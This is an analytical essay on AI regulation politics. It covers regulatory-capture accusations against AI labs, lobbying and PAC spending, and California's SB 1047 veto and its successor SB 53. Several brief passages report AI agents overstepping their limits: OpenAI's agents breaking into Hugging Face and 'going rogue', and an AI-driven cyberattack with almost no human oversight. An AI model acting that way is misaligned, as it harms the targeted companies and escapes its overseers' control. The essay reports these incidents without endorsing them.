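Leading the Future copied this closely. Josh Vlasto, a former spokesman for Fairshake, helps to run it, and it too has spent large sums against a few opponents and made small gifts to likely winners in both parties. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the small gifts reward loyalty and improve the fund's win rate. Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

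Silicon Valley companies had fought expensive campaigns over ordinary regulation before. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies spent more than $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, in a dispute over wages and benefits. Andreessen Horowitz had been an early investor in Lyft.

Given these campaigns, the investors would very likely have built a fund against AI rules once states began to pass any, even without the warnings, though the fund might have looked different. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170.5 million in 2026, more than twice as much as all the AI groups together, so any anger the warnings caused did not make AI investors outspend them. But the warnings and the laws that followed seem to have influenced whom the AI investors attacked, and e/acc gave them language for presenting a preference for light regulation as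 a moral cause.

The 2026 results also complicate The Argument's idea that this method works when voters aren't paying attention. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the costliest defeat was again over cryptocurrency. The industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Cryptocurrency had not become a major public issue in the meantime. The national swing to the Democrats probably mattered more than either industry's reputation, so the AI fund's losses aren't proof that public alarm about AI defeated it.

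A clearer difference between the two industries is that AI investors faced opponents who had money. According to Politico's count, as reported by ynet, groups in favour of AI regulation spent $44.4 million on the midterms and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Some of the people behind the pro-regulation groups were engineers who had grown rich from a technology they feared. Many of the best-known people in that position, including Anthropic's founders, had taken AI risk seriously long before 2023, through the conversations and small networks that the early caution recommended. Those years of caution helped to produce donors who now pay for some of the loudest advertising on the subject.

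## The charge that safety advocates help large companies capture regulation

Anthropic's critics suspect that it pays for a campaign for AI rules because those rules would hurt its competitors more than itself. Opponents of AI safety laws have similarly argued since 2023 that talk of extinction helps a few rich companies achieve regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. That would be worse than unpopularity, because the warnings would be strengthening the companies that build the technology.

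The accusation can mean at least four things, and people who make it often slide from one to another:

- Advocates don't believe their own warnings and are using fear to get something else.
- Advocates are sincere, but large companies use their warnings to win favourable rules.
- A few donors have too much influence over officials and the people who advise them.
- A particular rule would entrench large companies, whatever its supporters' motives.

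The motives of the people who draft or support a bill do not determine whether it entrenches large companies or does other harm.

### How a company can gain from a rule it pays to obey

Some of the costs of obeying a rule hardly change with a company's size. A developer needs a safety plan, testers, secure computers and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company spreads these costs over far more revenue. If the costs drive some small rivals out of business, the large company may gain enough of their customers to more than make up for its own.

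Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs every developer $40 million a year. One large company has revenue of $10 billion, so the rule costs it 0.4% of revenue. Four small companies each have revenue of $100 million and profit of $20 million. The rule turns each profit into a $20 million loss, and all four close. The large company picks up half of their combined $400 million in sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit. It gains $80 million and pays $40 million, so it is $40 million a year better off than without the rule. It would break even if it picked up only a quarter of their sales.

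| Invented case | Large company's new cost | Profit from rivals' customers | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers everyone | $40 million | $80 million | Gains $40 million |
| Rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million | $40 million | None | Loses $40 million |
| Rule covers everyone, but the large company already does what it requires | None | $80 million | Gains $80 million |

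The exemption protects the four small companies only while they stay small. One that grew to $500 million would have to start paying 8% of its revenue, twenty times the large company's share. Its managers might sell the company before it reached that size.

In a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen applied an older version of this idea to AI, the alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists" that the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. Yandle's example was laws that stopped shops selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because people who couldn't buy a legal drink bought an illegal one. The two groups didn't need to cooperate or even like each other for the bootleggers to profit from the Baptists' respectable argument.

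Andreessen sets the story in Prohibition and says that AI has its own Baptists, who truly fear the technology, and bootleggers, who stand to profit from restrictions. He argues that the bootleggers usually win because they are more cynical. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis. The banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are now much larger, but that doesn't show that the Act enlarged them, because strong banks had already absorbed weak ones during the crisis. We also can't tell from the model whether a rule is worth having, because a Sunday law may reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers like it. Andreessen accepts that people should judge the arguments on their merits.

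He applies the model too broadly when he counts people paid to work on AI safety as bootleggers. A bootlegger profits from the law itself, whereas a safety researcher draws the same salary whether or not a bill passes. His standard would also cast suspicion on anyone paid to study a danger, and on any investor whose companies would have to obey the rules.

### Altman's request for licences

Sam Altman was the first to face the accusation. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before Congress to plead for regulation.

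Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing contains evidence for both sides. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with such an agency, Altman said it might slow American companies until China or someone else overtook them, and it might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects needed room to work. Gary Marcus, another witness, then raised the danger of regulatory capture, in which officials might appear to act while nothing changed except that small companies could no longer afford to compete.

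Moments later Welch compared an AI licence to the licence for a nuclear reactor, which very few companies build, and Altman called it "a great analogy". Altman had also told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to make the most advanced models, and that this had dangers but also made the companies easier to watch. Someone who suspected capture could have quoted both remarks.

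His threshold would have spared small companies until their models became as capable as OpenAI's, which is when they would become serious competitors. This weakens his assurance but does not prove bad faith, because any rule aimed at the most dangerous models has to start somewhere near the frontier.

OpenAI's conduct that year is harder to reconcile with a plan to win strict laws by frightening people. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that in 2023 OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. Google and Meta also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models, and all three companies opposed SB 1047 the following year. The institute organised the pause letter and is a party to these disputes, but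 its account of the lobbying is unfavourable to the companies. They may still have wanted some rules, such as mild national ones that replaced stricter state laws. Marcus's warning about rules that change little fits this conduct better than the theory that the companies wanted harsh ones.

### Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng also gave a motive when, in October 2023, he accused large technology companies of lying. He said that some of them would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that lobbyists were using the fear of extinction to argue for damaging laws. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). His reply is good evidence that he wasn't speaking for a company, though it doesn't clear the companies Ng accused.

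The field's history also suggests that advocates are sincere. MIRI worried about AI for two decades, mostly before any company had a chatbot to protect. The pause letter asked OpenAI to stop training stronger models, and Yudkowsky wanted to shut down its largest computing clusters. People secretly working for OpenAI would have chosen demands less harmful to the company. The claim that advocates as a group are insincere is therefore the weakest of the four, though individual company heads had more reason to slant what they said.

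Unlike Ng, Yann LeCun distinguished between people who sought regulatory capture and people who helped them unintentionally. Futurism quotes him accusing Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". But he told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to ban open research and protect their own business. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, took a similar view, though her position was far from that of Silicon Valley's investors. She thought large companies were using a quasi-religious ideology to promote their products and distract people from problems such as copyright theft.

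Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture in an interview reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He said that misinformation, misuse and loss of control all needed attention, and that it was better to start discussing control early than on the eve of something dangerous. LeCun had an interest too, since his employer, Meta, was giving away its LLaMA models and stood to lose from restrictions on open ones. As The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (December 2023) put it, technology leaders who called for regulation were also lobbying hard for rules that favoured them.

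LeCun's claim that safety advocates inadvertently help large companies is hard to dismiss, because it requires only that the companies find the warnings useful. He also predicted that successful "fearmongering" would inevitably leave a few companies in control of AI. In the following years, most of the largest developers opposed the rules that safety advocates proposed, so if the advocates were helping them, the companies did not recognise it.

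After Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack with almost no human oversight and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun returned to the theme. According to The Decoder, he accused companies of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules against open models. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company, so the fear had some basis, even if Anthropic hoped to use it to its advantage.

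### Donors, fellows and a compliance company

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows were steering officials' attention towards distant catastrophes and licensing, which could help leading companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

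Safety advocates did have ties to AI companies. Landau-Taylor recounts that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board after the funder's 2017 grant to OpenAI. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario in 2021, and Karnofsky left the OpenAI board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his seat. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, $10.5 million for work on AI governance, to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. Matheny was also briefly a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, but stepped down to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work.

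These connections make it reasonable to ask whether the advice was independent, and disclosure answers only part of that question. The effect of the money is much less clear. A fellow's salary doesn't decide how a senator votes, and people who share a donor can disagree. The Center for AI Safety, which Landau-Taylor counts as part of the same coalition, co-sponsored SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill qualified support. In a letter quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs but that the company was not certain.

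The charge against Dan Hendrycks was more personal. In July 2024 Pirate Wires, a technology news site hostile to the bill, reported that he had co-founded a company selling AI safety compliance while his organisation was co-sponsoring the bill. His stake in the company fits the bootlegger model much better than a researcher's salary does, because a law that requires safety checks gives such a company customers. In response, Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to do the same.

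His public record makes it unlikely that profit was his main motive. He had shifted much of his time to outreach in 2022, and his organisation published the extinction statement more than a year before the company launched. But he should have foreseen the conflict of interest, and selling the stake after an exposé helped his reputation less than never holding it would have. Publicity made the story worth reporting, but an adviser who avoided publicity and held the same stake would have had the same conflict, with fewer people checking for it.

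Ng repeated the argument in his letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), written after the governor vetoed the bill. He complained that people had redefined "AI safety" to mean speculative dangers, which left room for lobbying that could "enrich a small number of people". He didn't say who would profit. He thanked the investors who fought the bill, including Andreessen, but these investors also had money at stake.

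### Sacks against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark's public warning thus prompted the attack, although Sacks's complaint was about laws.

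Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53, California's new transparency law for AI developers, only because Congress had not acted. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* also reports his argument that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could help the whole industry, as labels help the food and medicine industries.

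A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it but not to start-ups below the threshold. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

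Sacks's charge is weak when applied to SB 53. In the invented example, an exemption like SB 53's makes the large company worse off. A critic can still say that legislators may lower the threshold later, or that many state laws together will cost more than any one of them. Those fears about future laws are reasonable, but they don't show that Anthropic was trying to shut out start-ups in 2025, when it was the only major laboratory to support the bill.

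Both sides had allies with interests at stake. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and Reid Hoffman, the investor who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", said his firm had invested in it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained more broadly that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to impose its laws on the whole country through California, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

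The quarrel resumed in August 2026. Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast and warned that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei answered that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that most of the rules it supported exempted companies based on their revenue, training costs or the capability of their models. He also thought that AI concentrates economic power anyway, because of the computing it needs.

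Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. San Francisco's restaurants have to obey many rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant is cheap to open. Amodei prefers to compare his proposed regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, and two companies make most of the world's large airliners. Developing an airliner costs so much that few companies would do it even without safety rules, much as the cost of computing limits the number of frontier AI developers. A company that can afford billions of dollars of computing can probably afford a testing team. Compliance costs would matter more to a developer who found a much cheaper way to reach the frontier.

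### Rules on open models

Size exemptions protect developers of open-weight models much less, because anyone can download and run those models' trained parameters. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned officials about powerful open-weight models, and that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Amodei argues that a developer who has released the weights can't withdraw access, improve the safeguards or stop misuse. That is true regardless of his commercial interest. A rule requiring developers to do those things would in practice ban open release, even by small developers.

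This is the strongest case for the claim that a rule would entrench large companies. Safety concerns and commercial interest would both lead Anthropic to support the restriction, so outsiders can infer little about its motives from that support. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, worries that losing access to Chinese open models would be a serious problem for researchers. OpenAI, which publishes an open model of its own, says that openness has a place within a national framework, but by July it had not explained how that would work.

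### What the companies now ask for

By July 2026 the heads of the three leading laboratories had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI. In the table, the information on the proposals comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the information on the earlier conduct comes mostly from the Future of Life Institute's survey.

| Company | Proposal for governing frontier AI | Earlier conduct |
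|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal agency that can block a model's release from its first day | Supported SB 53 and opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | A standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, with reviews that begin as voluntary | An industry group representing Google opposed SB 53 |
| OpenAI | A US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries | Supported federal pre-emption of state laws in 2025 |

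Axios points out that these companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. DeepMind's plan also risks a different kind of capture, since companies that pay for a standards body may persuade it to set easy standards. That would hurt safety advocates as much as harsh standards would hurt start-ups.

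OpenAI has changed its position most. Altman called for licensing before the Senate in 2023, but when he returned in May 2025 he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI (Fortune, 2025). In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor against a patchwork of state rules and made the argument about compliance costs that critics now use against the company: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Accounts of its position on SB 53 differ. Fortune says it lobbied against the bill, the Future of Life Institute lists no public stance, and The Decoder says OpenAI announced that it could live with the bill only after it had passed.

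In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal framework. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face. The next month it asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, on the "moat" that such requirements could build around established companies. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. He gave no figures, and SB 53's exemption would cover most of the upstarts he was worried about unless legislators extended the law.

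Then, on 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to the company's concern that AI could speed up its own development and to the agents that had gone rogue. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Lehane wanted them to apply to the "handful" of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and not to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from it. Lehane also said that the rules should not entrench incumbents or be used to restrict open models. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent assessors, and admitted that it had previously declined to back some of them.

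As written, this proposal would not shut out small companies, but it could still benefit OpenAI. The company had already paid for new safeguards, which it said had caused great cost and delay, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them. A single national standard might also replace some state laws, and supporting regulation helps a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers. But a sincere company would also want its closest rivals bound to the precautions it already takes, since otherwise being careful puts it at a disadvantage. People who worry about a race between laboratories have asked for this.

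The details of the bills companies support are a better guide to their motives than their announcements. In July OpenAI endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that lacked the civil penalties and the independent testing every six months in the version Anthropic supported. By September it said it also supported independent audits there. Its president, Greg Brockman, had helped pay for the campaign against state rules. A company with a settled plan to capture regulation would probably have been more consistent.

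### Whether quieter advocacy would have looked cleaner

Publicity gave the charge a much larger audience. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement alongside independent scientists. A campaign without company heads' signatures would have been harder to present as a front for their companies, though far fewer newspapers would have covered it.

But a private campaign would have been no safer from Politico's story, and it would have looked more like capture. Officials would have heard from advocates and companies in closed meetings, which is how people usually imagine capture. Krishnan accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" laws, even though legislators had debated SB 53 in public. He would have had a better case if the groups had worked only through private briefings.

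Most of the connections that made the charge believable were also older than the warnings. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when people in the field still relied on private persuasion and saw a board seat as a way to make the company safer.

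## Why California's SB 1047 was vetoed, and what followed

Supporters of the early caution can cite the veto of SB 1047 more easily than any other loss since 2023. California's legislature had passed the bill to prevent AI catastrophes, and its backers had openly cited extinction as one of the reasons for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. But companies and investors had fought the bill hard, and they might have fought any bill that cost them as much, whatever the reasons given for it.

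### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), placed duties on developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further) could also become responsible for it. In June 2024, analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill would have applied to none of them.

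The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to protect a model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy, all before training the model. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that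 rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify their biggest customers. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or up to 30% for later violations.

Wiener and the committees produced ten amended versions of the bill, with the largest changes in August. Anthropic had written in July to ask that the state hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing the rules before any harm occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin's summary for one of the sponsors, lists what Wiener then gave up. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, dropped the penalty of perjury for false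 certifications, and abandoned a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty of reasonable care. Other changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety plans, and yearly audits would start in 2026, whereas the June version had required outside certification only from 2028.

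### The votes, the coalition and the polls

Secondary accounts disagree on the final vote counts. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, for example, puts the Assembly vote at 41–9, but the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which names the members on each side, records 48–16. The other figures below come from the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

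| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April to 16 May | Three Senate committees | 9, 11 and 5 | 0 in each |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

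In the Assembly, nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against the bill, and two Republicans voted for it. The 48 votes in favour were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

The bill's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the bill to create a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported the bill, which made it harder to dismiss as the work of Democrats who dislike technology. Anthropic gave qualified support after the August amendments. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, also opposed it.

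Both sides claimed public support. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and wrote about the dispute in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, opponents released a poll with a loaded question, and supporters responded with one whose wording people from both sides had worked out together. In the second poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support in both parties and among technology workers. Alexander parodies the opponents' question instead of quoting it. The jointly worded poll is still the better guide to public opinion, because few people would have known anything about the bill beyond what the pollster told them. But it doesn't show how many of the 62% would have blamed the governor for a veto.

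### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's (2024) veto message begins with the industry's importance to California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection is that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size. He writes that rules for only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or even more dangerous. He also objects that the bill ignored how people use a model, so a large system would have to meet strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or critical decisions. Finally, he calls for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and mentions the dozen or more bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month.

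In his veto message, Newsom cited the danger from small models, which is a reason for a broader bill, and his concern for innovation, which is a reason for a narrower one. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to change it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the message line by line on his blog, thezvi, recalls that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier of the bill's "chilling effect" on small developers. Mowshowitz doesn't believe a broader bill would have had a better chance. He is probably right, since more companies would have had a reason to fight it.

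Still, the complaint about thresholds had some merit. Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who favoured the bill, conceded in June that a model below the threshold might one day be capable of critical harm and that models above it might turn out harmless. They also saw a problem with fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible for a modified model until someone else added nearly a third of the computing power that the threshold required. The final bill let a state agency revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, so a cheaper model would not have been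 covered, however dangerous it was.

Newsom also accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that "there's no problem here to solve". He thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, and promised to work on new legislation. He didn't mention extinction, effective altruism or doomers, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't influence him, because a governor who hopes to stay on good terms with both sides has no reason to insult one of them.

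### What the bill's supporters blamed

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported an explanation for the veto from anonymous people who had worked for the bill. They pointed to Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organise technology companies in his defence and gave $200,000 himself. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, as did Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, who Alexander thinks had a similar kind of influence. Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against the bill, but Alexander doubts that it had the most influence.

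Other evidence fits this account. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported an intense lobbying campaign by the industry, and Conway's later gift to Leading the Future shows that he was willing to spend money to oppose AI rules. Pressure from donors would also explain why Newsom's office did not propose changes earlier. But none of Alexander's sources claims to have heard what Conway told the governor, and people who have just lost a political fight tend to blame the winners' money. Alexander admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared. Newsom may also have been thinking about a run for president, as Mowshowitz suggests. Even if donors lobbied him hard, Newsom could still have meant what he wrote, because donors sometimes persuade politicians.

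Alexander also tried to estimate the bill's cost from share prices. The day before the veto, prediction markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33%. If it had threatened to do serious damage, AI shares should have jumped after the veto. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. But this method could detect only a large effect. If the law would have cut these companies' value by 1%, the veto would have raised their shares by about a third of a percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the largest listed companies faced ruin. Fear of the precedent, or worry about start-ups, better explains their opposition.

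### Whether the warnings cost the bill its signature

The warnings of 2023 helped the bill in the legislature. The June analysis quotes the pause letter at length, reproduces the extinction statement and lists prominent signatories of both. It calls the bill a strong framework for dealing with a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee then approved the bill 8–0.

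Opposition grew after that, even though Wiener was softening the bill on most points. Between May and August, the number of senators voting against it rose by eight, while the number voting for it fell by only two. The bill's purpose hadn't changed, but the industry's effort against it had grown, which suggests that cost and lobbying drove the increase in opposition. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some legislators may have begun to distrust the sponsors after Pirate Wires published its story about Dan Hendrycks's compliance company in July.

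The best evidence that the bill lost support because of its subject comes from Congress, where Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones, such as deepfakes and discrimination. Newsom's preference for "specific, known risks" is a milder version of the same complaint. So a bill about catastrophes was probably harder to pass than a bill about deepfakes. A private campaign would have had the same difficulty, though, because it too would have needed a bill. The bill's text was hardly sensational. It refers to weapons, cyberattacks and sums of money, and its legislative findings don't mention extinction.

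Some of the bill's origins were also private. According to Astral Codex Ten, an acquaintance of Alexander's explained AI risk to a state senator after working out her pitch in the car, and later learned that he had taken it to heart. Alexander considers this part of the story behind SB 1047. Wiener also got the idea from a series of San Francisco salons where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. The legislature had already endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018, which came out of a 2017 meeting of researchers and scholars and address catastrophic and existential risks. This approach was close to what people who favoured private persuasion had recommended, and it got a bill through both chambers. The bill's opponents then had to persuade only the governor, whom they had known longer.

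Soon after the veto, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that the fight had left safety advocates with all the harms of a polarised debate "and still no law". They had been able to present safety rules as common sense that few people opposed, but now any politician who proposed such rules could expect organised opposition. He thinks the two camps would have formed whether Newsom signed the bill or vetoed it, and he suspects that the common-sense pitch may always have been an illusion. If the camps would have formed either way, the damage came mostly from the attempt to legislate, which is also the cause he gives in his later account of how safety experts came to look partisan.

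### The laws that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help design better rules. The three were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie think tank. The bill's supporters were suspicious, mainly of Li. She had written that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, although the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz had also backed her start-up. Alexander mocked the idea that Newsom would produce a better law.

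The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check them, that the state collect incident reports, and that whistleblowers have legal protection. It also argued that legislators need not wait for harm before acting, and cited the tobacco industry's concealment of its own research as a reason to require disclosure. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

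| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
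| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Duty of reasonable care, and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Checks on computing customers | Yes | No |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

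SB 53 also selects developers by size, and its revenue test makes it narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed for covering too few models. His objection to size thresholds therefore can't have been decisive. His demand for evidence is a more plausible reason for the veto, since he asked for expert advice and signed a bill that followed it, and the disclosure that bill requires produces more evidence. Lobbying also remains a plausible explanation, because SB 53 dropped the provisions that exposed companies to the most expensive lawsuits.

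Critics of the veto had mostly expected a different outcome. SB 53 regulates the developers of dangerous models, though Mowshowitz had feared that Newsom would regulate only particular uses of AI. It also keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26, though Leicht thought the veto had made such thresholds "politically damaged goods". Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047 but believed that Newsom really did intend to regulate AI, came closest. After the veto he suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. Alexander replied that opponents had ignored every concession so far, and that Ball should show who would support an even weaker bill. Newsom later did, when he signed SB 53.

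SB 53 contained Ball's transparency and whistleblower provisions. Audits returned in some form in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, on independent assessors, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 813, probably because of both the bill's softer wording and the attack on Hugging Face.

Nate Soares's friend, who thought a milder SB 1047 might have survived, can now cite SB 53 as evidence. But by the time Newsom signed SB 53, he had an official report to rely on, and AI had improved for another year. Events in Sacramento haven't tested Soares's case for a stronger bill, and neither he nor his friend was arguing for silence about AI risk.

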